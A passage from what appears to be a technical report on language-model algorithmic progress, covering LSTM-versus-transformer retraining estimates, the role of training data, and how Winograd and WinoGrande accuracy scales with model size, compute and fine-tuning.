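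| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other improvements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two changes depend on scale, and together they supply 88% of the doublings.

The second row concerns how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the developer would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. The two rules perform about equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the formula in the paper gives Chinchilla a 1.2-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget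 and 7-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but whether they did is unknown for many models.

The figure of 352 is not directly comparable with 7.9 and 29, because it describes an early transformer trained under Kaplan's rule, while those describe a modern transformer with a good balance of size and data. The comparable figure at the 2023 budget is about 1,700, which is the total of 3,360 divided by 2 to remove the factor for mixture of experts.

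A total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 amounts to 2.1-fold a year. That total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the fitted exponents. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 32-fold gain in a decade, so developers of very small models may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

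### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer run in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated much further, because an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer, about 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the fitted curve reaches the required loss only at 8 × 10¹⁷.

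A small error in the exponents can therefore change the total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain across that range, so the experiments are much better evidence about where progress came from than about how large it was.

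The LSTM may also have had room for improvement. The researchers tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's and found that a second layer made it worse. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas developers have spent years learning to scale transformers. Settings can matter a lot. Leaving out dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. An LSTM training recipe that scaled better would shrink the transformer's advantage at large compute budgets.

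The exponents also depend on the text and how it is split into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, compared with 0.093 in this experiment. That gap is more than twice the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents, so repeating the experiment on different text could give quite different totals.

The original transformer paper of 2017 provides an outside check. On English–German and English–French translation, its transformers matched or beat rivals trained with 23 and 52 times as much compute, and Sanderson and colleagues used these results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the task was different and one of the rivals was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not an LSTM.

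Steven Byrnes went further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimating that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He thinks the rapid trend in Ho and colleagues' study is largely a product of their method. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only scale. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, a comparison with the LSTM would show tenfold algorithmic progress in years without any new algorithm.

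In practice, the fit could easily credit some of transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs to the passage of time, because the formula uses the same exponents for both and models grew larger over the same years. A commenter doubted that the method would make this mistake, arguing, correctly in principle, that the records contain transformers of many sizes from different years, so the fit should find no progress if later ones were no better than earlier ones with the same compute.

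Another critic listed innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the critic thought was worth about a factor of 2 by itself. One of the researchers replied that their study, like Ho and colleagues', was meant to cover advances only up to 2023. That answers the criticism, but it also makes the paper poor evidence for Byrnes's estimate up to 2026.

Measuring progress in FLOP misses improvements that speed up training without reducing the FLOP it needs. FlashAttention did not improve the FLOP efficiency of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, but it cut the training time from 484 to 320 minutes, a large saving for a developer who pays for chips by the hour.

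### The rate depends on the baseline

When gains grow with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. One example is a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gain of these models over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because every increase in compute widens the transformer's advantage. The same models' gain over an ordinary transformer, in which every parameter is active, stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

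An estimate of zero progress relative to ordinary transformers is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The two estimates differ widely, but either would put that progress above zero and increase the scale-dependent share of the total.

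The baseline should depend on the question. Someone explaining how language models improved on the methods of 2012 can reasonably use the LSTM. A forecaster who wants to know how much compute next year's algorithms will save needs a current model as the baseline, because the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a current transformer.

### Progress that neither factor can claim alone

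Scale-dependent gains also make it harder to divide progress between compute and algorithms. The fitted curves can fill in a swap table for two architectures and two budgets. The entries give effective compute in doublings, starting from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP:

| | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0 | 16.6 |
| Modern transformer | 5.2 | 28.3 |

If the transformer comes first, it adds 5.2 doublings and the increase in compute adds 23.1, so algorithms account for 18% of the progress. If the increase in compute comes first, it adds 16.6 doublings and the transformer adds 11.7, so algorithms account for 41%. These percentages follow from the published curves and are as uncertain as the long extrapolation they depend on.

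The difference between 5.2 and 11.7 is 6.5 doublings, almost a quarter of the total, and it appears only when the better algorithm is combined with the larger budget. The Shapley value would split this gain equally between algorithms and compute, giving algorithms 30% of the total. Chess engines adapted to larger hardware produce the same kind of joint gain.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version. Studies of algorithmic progress usually assume

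capability = A × T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling either one doubles capability. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 100. Doubling T alone raises capability to 20,000. Doubling both raises it to 40,000. If algorithms improve first, they get no credit, and if compute grows first, they get half.

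Real language models probably lie between the two formulas, since the transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs. The appendix says the experiments "show conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for the largest models, because nobody has run the comparison at that scale, but the exponents clearly differ in the experiments.

If the second formula is closer to the truth, a halt in compute growth would eventually stop algorithmic progress too. Forethought illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the retraining study. With compute growing at its actual pace, the total algorithmic gain was 21,400-fold, a doubling roughly every seven months. The gain was only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the transformer.

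However, history may be a poor guide to such a halt. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments show which past inventions benefited from scale, but not what researchers would have invented with less compute.

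### Better text as a source of progress

All of these retraining experiments used the same training text for old and new methods. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that this leaves out the largest contribution, better data, and that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. The procedure was:

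1. Train combinations of recipe and text at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best one.
2. Test the best models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.
3. Find the smallest budget at which each newer recipe or collection matches the score of the 2019 version.
4. Divide the 2019 version's budget by that figure.

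At 10¹⁹ FLOP, this gave the factors of 12 for better text and 3.7 for better methods, so text supplied 65% of the doublings.

The two gains overlap more than the article suggests. Patel and Han call them mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The separate gains multiply to 44-fold, while the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination of recipe and text, text accounts for 92% of the joint gain when it improves first and 52% when it improves second. The main conclusion holds in either order, but only barely when text improves second.

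The result for recipes agrees reasonably well with the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to the transformer since 2017 were worth a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, and Patel and Han found a factor of 3.7 for the longer period to 2025. Both results suggest that changes to the transformer recipe have been worth a single-digit factor in small models.

Byrnes suggested a similar balance for nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient code 2.5 and better training text 8. He chose these factors to fit the total and did not test them, so they show only that his account is possible.

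The choice of test affects which training data looks best. One reader of *Pretraining progress is mostly data* objected that the comparison should have used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. But that would give an advantage to models trained on text similar to the test text. Benchmarks can also favour some training data. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have ranked the collections differently.

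For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes expects better training data to reduce that loss only slightly. Data quality probably matters much more for trends in benchmark scores.

The benefit of choosing text carefully also depends on model size. A small model can absorb little, so the choice matters a great deal. A large one can learn from a broad mixture, and strict filtering may force its developers to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text worked best. Gundlach and colleagues note that at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. The makers of one newer collection, however, claim a factor of 10.

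Changes to the model may become more valuable at the same time. Patel and Han point out that many of them were meant to keep very large training runs stable, and that small runs are rarely unstable. Their experiment would show almost no benefit from such a change, even if large models could not be trained without it. The result therefore applies to small models, and the balance could well be different for frontier models.

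Filtering also has a limit, since most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages. Further gains would have to come from new sources, such as text written by experts or by other models, which the experiment did not cover. Progress on data may still speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that many past improvements in text collections are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

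Data and algorithms are also becoming harder to separate. Beren sees signs that algorithms have recently contributed more than they did between 2022 and 2024. Beren's clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. But a model can learn this way only if it already succeeds some of the time, and Beren credits better training data with making that possible.

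## Reading Winograd accuracy against model size and training compute

Loss and benchmark averages combine many abilities. A Winograd schema tests a single one, working out what a pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy with "large" and to the suitcase with "small". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know that large things do not fit into small ones.

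Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. A program can get through a conversation with jokes and evasions, but a schema has one right answer. They wanted problems that people find trivial but that a program cannot solve by counting which words tend to occur together. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

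### Three versions of the test

| Version | Problems | Task | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 273, written by experts | Choose which of two nouns the pronoun means | 92% in one study, 96.5% in another |
| SuperGLUE version | 804, many of them from WSC273 | Decide whether the pronoun refers to a given noun | 100% |
| WinoGrande | About 44,000, written by paid online workers | Choose which of two nouns or names fills a blank | 94% |

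SuperGLUE is a collection of language tests from 2019. Developers usually report WinoGrande accuracy on a set of 1,267 problems reserved for validation.

The same model can score very differently on the three versions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on all of them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Zero-shot, meaning with no solved examples in the prompt, the largest model scored 88.3% on WSC273, 70.2% on WinoGrande and 65.4% on the SuperGLUE version. The last score is barely above the 63.5% that a program would get by answering "no" to every validation problem. Smaller GPT-3 models scored between 57 and 66% on the SuperGLUE version, with no clear trend, so 1,400 times as much compute appears to have made almost no difference when measured on this version alone.

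The format is the likely reason. On the SuperGLUE version, GPT-3 had to write out the noun in reply to an exam-style question, while on the other two it only had to assign the higher probability to the correct one of two texts. With 32 examples in the prompt, GPT-3's score on the SuperGLUE validation problems rose to 75%.

### How a language model answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so nobody needs to ask it a question. The usual procedure is:

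1. Replace the pronoun with each of the two candidates.
2. Calculate the probability of each resulting text.
3. Count the candidate with the higher probability as the model's answer.

There are two ways to do step 2. Full scoring compares the probabilities of the whole sentences. Since both sentences open with the same words, this amounts to comparing

P(candidate | opening) × P(ending | opening and candidate).

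Partial scoring drops the first factor and compares only how well the ending fits each candidate. The two methods can give different answers, as these invented probabilities for the sentence with "large" show:

| | Trophy | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the noun after "because the" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "is too large" after that noun | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |

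Full scoring wrongly picks the suitcase because the model gives that word a higher probability before it reaches the ending, while partial scoring correctly picks the trophy. If a model gave one noun a high enough probability relative to the other, full scoring would pick that noun in both sentences of a pair, and the model would get exactly half of them right.

Brown and colleagues used partial scoring for WSC273 and WinoGrande. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2022), Li, Kuncoro and colleagues tested DeepMind's Gopher models by scoring everything from the candidate onwards, averaged per token. Unlike partial scoring, this method includes the candidate's own probability, so Gopher's zero-shot WinoGrande score of 71.1% and GPT-3's 70.2% are not strictly comparable.

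To measure how much such choices matter, Li and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model under different scoring rules and text formats. Its WinoGrande accuracy ranged from 59.7 to 62.0%. The same model scored 64.6% in their main results, so the full range is about five points. A gap of two or three points between models from different developers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

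### Eight models trained on the same amount of text

The history of the test does not show how much model size contributes, because size changed together with compute and training method. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), researchers first built LSTMs specially for the task, then switched to large general models such as BERT, and later to the larger T5 and GPT-3. Over the same years, they used increasing amounts of additional training data for the task.

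The GPT-3 models allow a cleaner comparison. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes with the same basic design on 300 billion tokens each. All scores in the table are zero-shot:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 66.3% | 52.0% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 72.9% | 52.1% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 74.7% | 57.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 76.9% | 58.7% |
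| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 85.7% | 64.5% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 87.9% | 67.9% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 88.3% | 70.2% |

WinoGrande is much harder. The largest model scored lower on it than the 350-million-parameter model did on WSC273. The WSC273 scores may be somewhat too high, because many of the problems appeared in GPT-3's training text.

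Compute grew 1,400-fold, or 3.14 orders of magnitude, from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy rose by 22.0 points on WSC273 and 18.2 points on WinoGrande, or 7.0 and 5.8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

### What the floor and the ceiling do to the slope

These averages conceal large differences along the curve. A model near the 50% floor or the 100% ceiling has little room to move. Log-odds correct for this by stretching the scale near its ends, but ordinary log-odds treat 0% as the floor. A version suited to two-choice tests takes three steps:

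1. Assume that the model knows some answers and guesses the rest. If it is right on a share p of the problems, it knows k = 2p − 1 of them.
2. Calculate ln(k/(1 − k)), the log-odds of knowing an answer.
3. Divide the rise in log-odds by the number of tenfold increases in compute.

An accuracy of 57.4%, for example, gives k = 0.148 and log-odds of −1.75. At 67.9%, k is 0.358 and the log-odds are −0.58.

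| Gain per tenfold compute | WSC273, points | WinoGrande, points | WSC273, log-odds | WinoGrande, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 760 million parameters | 10.7 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| 760 million to 13 billion | 10.8 | 8.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

In the middle range, WSC273 accuracy seems to rise more with compute than WinoGrande accuracy when measured in percentage points, but the slopes are the same in log-odds. WinoGrande gained fewer points there because its scores were closer to the floor. The slopes match exactly partly by luck, since the tests contain so few problems.

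The WinoGrande figure of 1.82 is unusable because the slope from the smallest model's score depends almost entirely on chance. The standard error of an accuracy p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.4 points for a score near 50% on 1,267 problems, so that model's 52.0% is indistinguishable from guessing. Its log-odds could lie anywhere below about −2.2. A fit in log-odds should leave out models that do not clearly score above chance.

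At the top of the range, accuracy nearly stops improving, even when measured in log-odds. Setting the ceiling at 95% instead of 100%, to allow for problems on which even people disagree, raises the last WSC273 slope only from 0.04 to 0.06, so the ceiling does not explain why the curve flattens. Two other explanations are more plausible.

Random error could account for part of it. On WSC273, the difference between 87.9% and 88.3% is a single problem. Each score has a standard error of two points, so the true gain could be zero or several points.

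The largest model also had too little text for its size. It trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 23 for the model with 13 billion parameters. The GPT-3 curve therefore shows the effect of adding parameters while holding text fixed. This is a poor use of a large amount of compute because, under the Chinchilla scaling law, adding parameters doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

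The gain from scale also depends on the prompt. With 50 solved examples, WinoGrande accuracy rose from 70.0% at 13 billion parameters to 77.7% at 175 billion, or 6.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. With no examples, a tenfold increase added only 2.0 points. The zero-shot score evidently understated what the largest model had learned. Examples did not clearly help on WSC273, where the largest model scored 88.3% with none, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with seven.

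### Separating size from length of training

A developer can use ten times the compute on a larger model, on more text, or on both. The eight GPT-3 models differ in size but not in the amount of training text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a set of models that lets researchers study the effects of both.

They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each, in exactly the same order. They saved 154 copies of every model during training, called checkpoints, most of them at intervals of 2.1 billion tokens. Anyone can download them and run three comparisons:

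1. Compare the final checkpoints of different sizes. This gives the effect of size with text held fixed, as in the GPT-3 curve.
2. Compare successive checkpoints of one model. This gives the effect of longer training with size held fixed.
3. Compare checkpoints that took equal compute. The 12-billion-parameter model after 32 billion tokens had used about as much as the 1.4-billion-parameter model after all 300 billion, counting parameters as Biderman and colleagues recommend, without those that only convert tokens into numbers and back.

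The second comparison probably understates how well short training works. The developers lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run, as is usual, so an early checkpoint likely performs somewhat worse than a model whose entire training was planned for that amount of text.

At the final Pythia checkpoints, accuracy rises with model size much as it does for GPT-3. Gu and Dao, who compared Pythia with their Mamba models in 2023, measured zero-shot WinoGrande accuracy of 51.9% at 160 million parameters, 57.2% at 1.4 billion and 61.3% at 6.9 billion. GPT-3 models of similar size scored 52.0%, 58.7% and 64.5%. The smallest of these Pythia models scored barely above chance even after training on 300 billion tokens, almost 2,000 per parameter, so longer training does not substitute for more parameters at that size.

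Biderman and colleagues found a related interaction on other tasks. From about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters became more accurate on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. Smaller models trained on the same text showed little of this effect. Some benefits of longer training may therefore appear only in models above a certain size.

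Among large models, however, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher, a model four times its size, because it was trained on almost five times as much data. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Gopher, which has 280 billion, on 300 billion tokens. Both training runs used about the same compute. DeepMind reported zero-shot WinoGrande scores of 74.9% for Chinchilla and 70.1% for Gopher.

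Meta then trained small models for much longer still. Its first LLaMA models, from 2023, scored as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | WinoGrande, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² | 70.1% |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 73.0% |
| 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 76.0% |
| 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 77.0% |

The smallest LLaMA model matched the largest GPT-3 model with about an eighth of the training compute. Longer training is not the only reason for the difference, because Meta also used different text and a newer design.

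More training text eventually stops helping, and this seems to happen sooner in small models. Llama 2, released a few months later, was trained on two trillion tokens. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 69.2%, no better than its predecessor, which was trained on half as much text. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 80.2%, an improvement of three points. Any estimate of the accuracy gained per tenfold increase in compute therefore needs to come with a description of how the developer divided that compute between model size and text.

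### The record since 2022

Most later reports give WinoGrande scores with five examples in the prompt:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | WinoGrande, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 2024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 78.8% |

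After PaLM, the top score rose more slowly, by a few percentage points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 differ by one point, which is within sampling error. Both are about six points below the human score of 94%, but unclear problems may explain part of that gap. The human score is based on a majority vote of three people, which removes many individual mistakes.

Gemma 3 scored six points lower than PaLM on WinoGrande, although it used about as much training compute (2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2.5 × 10²⁴) and had the benefit of three more years of better methods. This is not a fair test of those methods, because Google kept the model small so that it would take little compute to run, and trained it on over 500 tokens per parameter, far more than the number that gives the best result for a given amount of training compute. Google also aimed for abilities that WinoGrande does not measure, such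 as mathematics, use of images and many languages.

Still, the comparison gives a reason not to apply a general rate of algorithmic progress to WinoGrande. If the compute needed for a given WinoGrande score had fallen threefold a year, Gemma 3 would have had the equivalent of about 27 times PaLM's compute. There may have been little algorithmic progress on WinoGrande, as Zhang and colleagues found for four other benchmarks.

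Developers of the largest commercial models have mostly stopped featuring WinoGrande scores. OpenAI listed one for GPT-4, and Anthropic for Claude 3, but neither included one in the main results for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024. By then, a difference of a point or two was no longer enough to rank the best models. Developers of open models, such as the Gemma team, continued to report the score for models that had not yet had instruction training.

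The figures from 2020 to 2024 are useful for estimating how accuracy rose with size and compute, but not for estimating what the best models of 2026 can do. Those models can also reason before they answer, which the usual probability comparison does not allow.

### A forecast of impossibly large models

In 2022, Li and colleagues estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach human accuracy on four tests of everyday knowledge. For three of the tests, they estimated between 100 trillion and a million trillion (10¹⁸) parameters. The largest models of this kind then had about half a trillion. They concluded that making models larger might not bring them to human performance, at least in the near future, and suggested that learning from images and physical interaction was more promising.

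The forecast is narrower than it may sound. It concerns dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, tested zero-shot and without further training on such problems. The procedure was:

1. Test six models of the Gopher family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters.
2. Fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters.
3. Extend the line until it reaches the human score.

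| Test | What it covers | Human accuracy | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a story or set of instructions continues | 95% | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 95% | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun resolution | 94% | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions | 84% | over 10¹⁸ |

The WinoGrande estimate is easy to reproduce. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 51.3, 52.0, 52.2, 58.1, 64.6 and 71.1%. The fitted line rises by 5.7 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and passes through 58.2% at about 1.35 billion parameters. Reaching 94% requires another 35.8 points, which is 6.2 tenfold increases, so the model would need about 2,300 trillion parameters.

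That number depends heavily on which data are used. The three smallest models scored close to chance, so their scores are little help in estimating the slope. Leaving out the smallest two lowers the estimate to 650 trillion, and leaving out all three raises it to 4,100 trillion. Fitting the line to scores with 64 examples in the prompt gives about 375 trillion. Using log-odds for the three largest models hardly changes the estimate, so the straight line was not the main problem.

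Later models show where the forecast went wrong. The table compares their zero-shot scores with what the line predicts for their size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted by the line | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 70.3% | 70.2% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 73.1% | 81.1% |
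| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 62.2% | 70.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.9% | 77.0% |

The two large models trained on about as much text as Gopher fell almost exactly on the line. This agreement slightly overstates how well the line fits, since developers scored their models differently and some of the smaller GPT-3 models were up to four points above it. But all the models trained on much more text were seven to nine points above the line, a larger gap than scoring differences are likely to produce. According to the line, a model would need about 13 trillion parameters to match PaLM's 81.1%, 24 times as many as PaLM had.

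Li and colleagues measured the value of extra parameters at a fixed 300 billion tokens and correctly found it to be small, but they mistakenly treated this as the value of scaling in general. Their estimate for WinoGrande was already hard to defend when they presented the study at a conference, because PaLM had appeared eight months earlier, in April 2022. The line may even have overstated the benefit of size alone, because a model with 2,000 trillion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens would still have been limited by its data.

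On HellaSwag, for which the forecast was far less pessimistic, GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples in the prompt, about the human level. On WinoGrande, the best scores in the record above are below the human level of 94%. Nobody has published a dense model close to 100 trillion parameters, so the literal claim about human-level accuracy is untested. But extrapolating the line gives a score of 87.5% at 170 trillion parameters, or at about 40 trillion when the line is fitted to the scores with 64 examples. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in March 2023.

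## How much training method moves Winograd scores at a given size

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, reported that RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, answered 90.1% of WSC273 correctly after training on about 41,000 labelled pronoun problems. The following year, the largest GPT-3 model scored 88.3% zero-shot, without such training but with about 500 times as many parameters. Training method can therefore matter as much as a very large difference in size, though training on labelled problems is only one of the methods that raised scores.

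### Choosing text to suit the questions

Before 2018, the best published result on WSC273 was 52.8%, barely better than guessing. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, were the first to do much better with language models. They trained large LSTMs on ordinary text and used them to pick the more probable candidate. One model scored 56.4%, and ten models together scored 61.5%.

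They then built a new set of training text by ranking web documents by how many short word sequences each shared with the test questions and keeping the top 0.1%. This left nearly a million documents, most of them stories in which several characters act in turn. A single model trained on these documents scored 62.6%, which was 6.2 points, or 17 questions, above the first single model and also higher than the earlier ten models combined. Adding four models trained on the new text to the original ten brought the final score to 63.7%.

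Trinh and Le chose the selected documents, which did not come with answers, after seeing the questions, so part of the gain may not carry over to other pronoun problems. They also tried a transformer trained on Wikipedia, which scored only 54.1%. One run on different text does not fairly test the design, but using a transformer was clearly not enough by itself to solve the problem.

### Adding labelled problems

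Fine-tuning on labelled pronoun problems brought much larger gains. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers of almost the same size, so their results on WSC273 show the effect of training fairly directly:

| Model | Labelled problems used | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.3% |
| BERT | About 1,900, written by students | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa | About 1,900, written by students | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | About 41,000, from WinoGrande | 90.1% |

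Training on the students' problems added about 12 points to BERT's score. Six of the problems closely resemble questions in WSC273, but this overlap could account for at most 2.2 of those points. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) combined the students' problems with a large set of automatically generated ones and reached 72.5%, hardly more than BERT scored with the students' problems alone.

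Replacing BERT with RoBERTa added another 11 points. Part of this gain came from compute, because RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer and on more text, but they also refined the training procedure. On WinoGrande itself, with the same labelled problems, BERT scored 64.9% and RoBERTa 79.1%.

Later systems combined fine-tuning with larger models, new designs and practice on several tasks at once:

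| Model | Parameters | Labelled training data | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 million | WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| CompassMTL | 567 million | Dozens of language tasks | 90.5% |
| T5 | 3 billion | WinoGrande | 84.6% |
| T5 (UnifiedQA) | 11 billion | WinoGrande and question answering | 89.4% |
| T5 (UNICORN) | 11 billion | WinoGrande and other commonsense tests | 91.3% |
| ST-MoE-32B | 269 billion | WinoGrande | 96.1% |

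*TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (2020) reports the result for the smaller T5. ST-MoE-32B, a mixture-of-experts model that Google described in 2022, passed the human score of 94%.

CompassMTL came within a point of UNICORN with about a twentieth of the parameters. Its developers started from DeBERTa, a transformer that represents a word's meaning and its position separately, and trained it on many tasks together. The comparison does not show how much each of these choices contributed. The gain from the smaller T5 to UNICORN is just as hard to attribute, because both the model and the set of tasks grew.

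On the SuperGLUE version of the test, DeBERTa scored 95.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 93.8% for T5, which has 11 billion. That version has fewer than 150 test questions, so the scores differ by only three questions. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one, but three questions is too small a difference to show that it was better.

### Labelled examples are an extra input

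The ratio of GPT-3's training compute to RoBERTa's is a poor measure of compute-equivalent gain because it barely reflects RoBERTa's use of labelled problems. Training on them takes almost no compute. If each of the 40,938 problems comes to 25 tokens, and the model reads each one twice (once with each candidate) in each of five passes through the set, it trains on about 10 million tokens. For a model with 355 million parameters, that takes 6 × 355 million × 10 million, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training the GPT-3 model of similar size took 30,000 times as much.

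The labels nevertheless had a large effect. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on different numbers of problems, and its validation scores can be matched with GPT-3's zero-shot scores:

| Labelled problems | RoBERTa | GPT-3 model with a similar score | Compute of that GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 58.6% | 1.3 billion parameters, 58.7% | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 2,558 | 66.9% | 13 billion parameters, 67.9% | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
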